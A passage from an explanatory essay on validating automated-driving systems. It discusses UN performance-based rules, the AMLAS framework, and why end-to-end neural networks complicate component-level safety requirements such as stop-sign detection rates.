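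The absence of fixed tests has advantages, because a manufacturer can tune a car to a standard dummy and a test written today may not suit next year's sensors. But it leaves the assessor to decide whether a miss rate is low enough and whether the test behind it was fair. An assessor of SMIRK would have had to notice that 99% in one chapter had become 97% in another. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, supports the rules but describes them in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the beginning of an evolving framework, not "the definitive validation of this technology".

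### End-to-end networks

Both worked examples set requirements for a detector whose output a tester can compare with labels. An end-to-end network like Tesla's turns camera images into driving commands and need not list any objects, so a tester may have no detections to check against a requirement such as detecting stop signs in 95% of frames.

This removes the basis of a component argument. A tester can no longer count missed detections, because the car's behaviour is the only output. Correct behaviour also reveals little about its cause. A car that stops at a stop sign may have responded to the line on the road or to the brake lights of the car in front, and may drive on when both are absent. After a crash like the one in Tempe, investigators would have no record of changing object classes from which to identify the rule to correct. AMLAS does not yet solve these problems, since it concentrates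 on supervised learning for perception and prediction, and Paterson and colleagues say that it needs further work for technologies that make driving decisions.

A network trained end to end can still output a list of the objects it has detected. Waymo's system, for example, passes on such a list alongside the network's internal features. Developers of a single large network can also train an extra output that lists pedestrians, and measure its misses in the usual way.

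This reply is weak because the car may not use the list to decide how to drive. The network could list the woman at dusk and still plan a path through her, or omit her and brake anyway. Suppose that in 1,000 staged encounters the list omits the pedestrian ten times and the car fails to brake eight times, but both happen in only three encounters. Even a perfect list might then not prevent the other five braking failures. Before using the list as evidence, a developer has to show that its errors and the car's errors coincide. One way is to remove a pedestrian from a simulated scene and check whether the list and the planned path both change.

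Another reply is to test the whole vehicle instead of arguing that the detector is safe as a component. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes the new UN rules as technology-neutral and performance-based, which leaves room for this approach. The requirement for stop signs would then be that the car stops at all but one in 2,000. Nobody would have to translate missed signs into frames and average precision, which is the step where the British example failed.

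The drawback is the number of tests. Each approach to a sign counts as one trial, so the claim needs 6,000 approaches without a failure, and a similar number for every other important situation. After retraining, the developer may have to repeat them all. In a modular system, a new detector leaves the braking rules unchanged, though the school-bus recall showed that an improvement in one part can make an old rule elsewhere dangerous. In an end-to-end network, the same weights may affect how the car treats stop signs, cyclists and roadworks. Simulation makes thousands of repeated trials practical, but the developer has to show that the network reacts to simulated images as it does to real ones.

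The objection to end-to-end networks is therefore right about requirements like those for the stop-sign detector, but it overstates what such requirements achieved, since meeting the detector's target did not show that the car would stop. An end-to-end design does lose the ability to test a small part thoroughly and keep the result when other parts change. A developer can restore some of this ability by adding an independent check, such as the simple lidar program that brakes for any sufficiently large stationary obstacle. The program's guarantee does not depend on how the main network works, so the program can have its own requirement, but a car with only cameras cannot use it.
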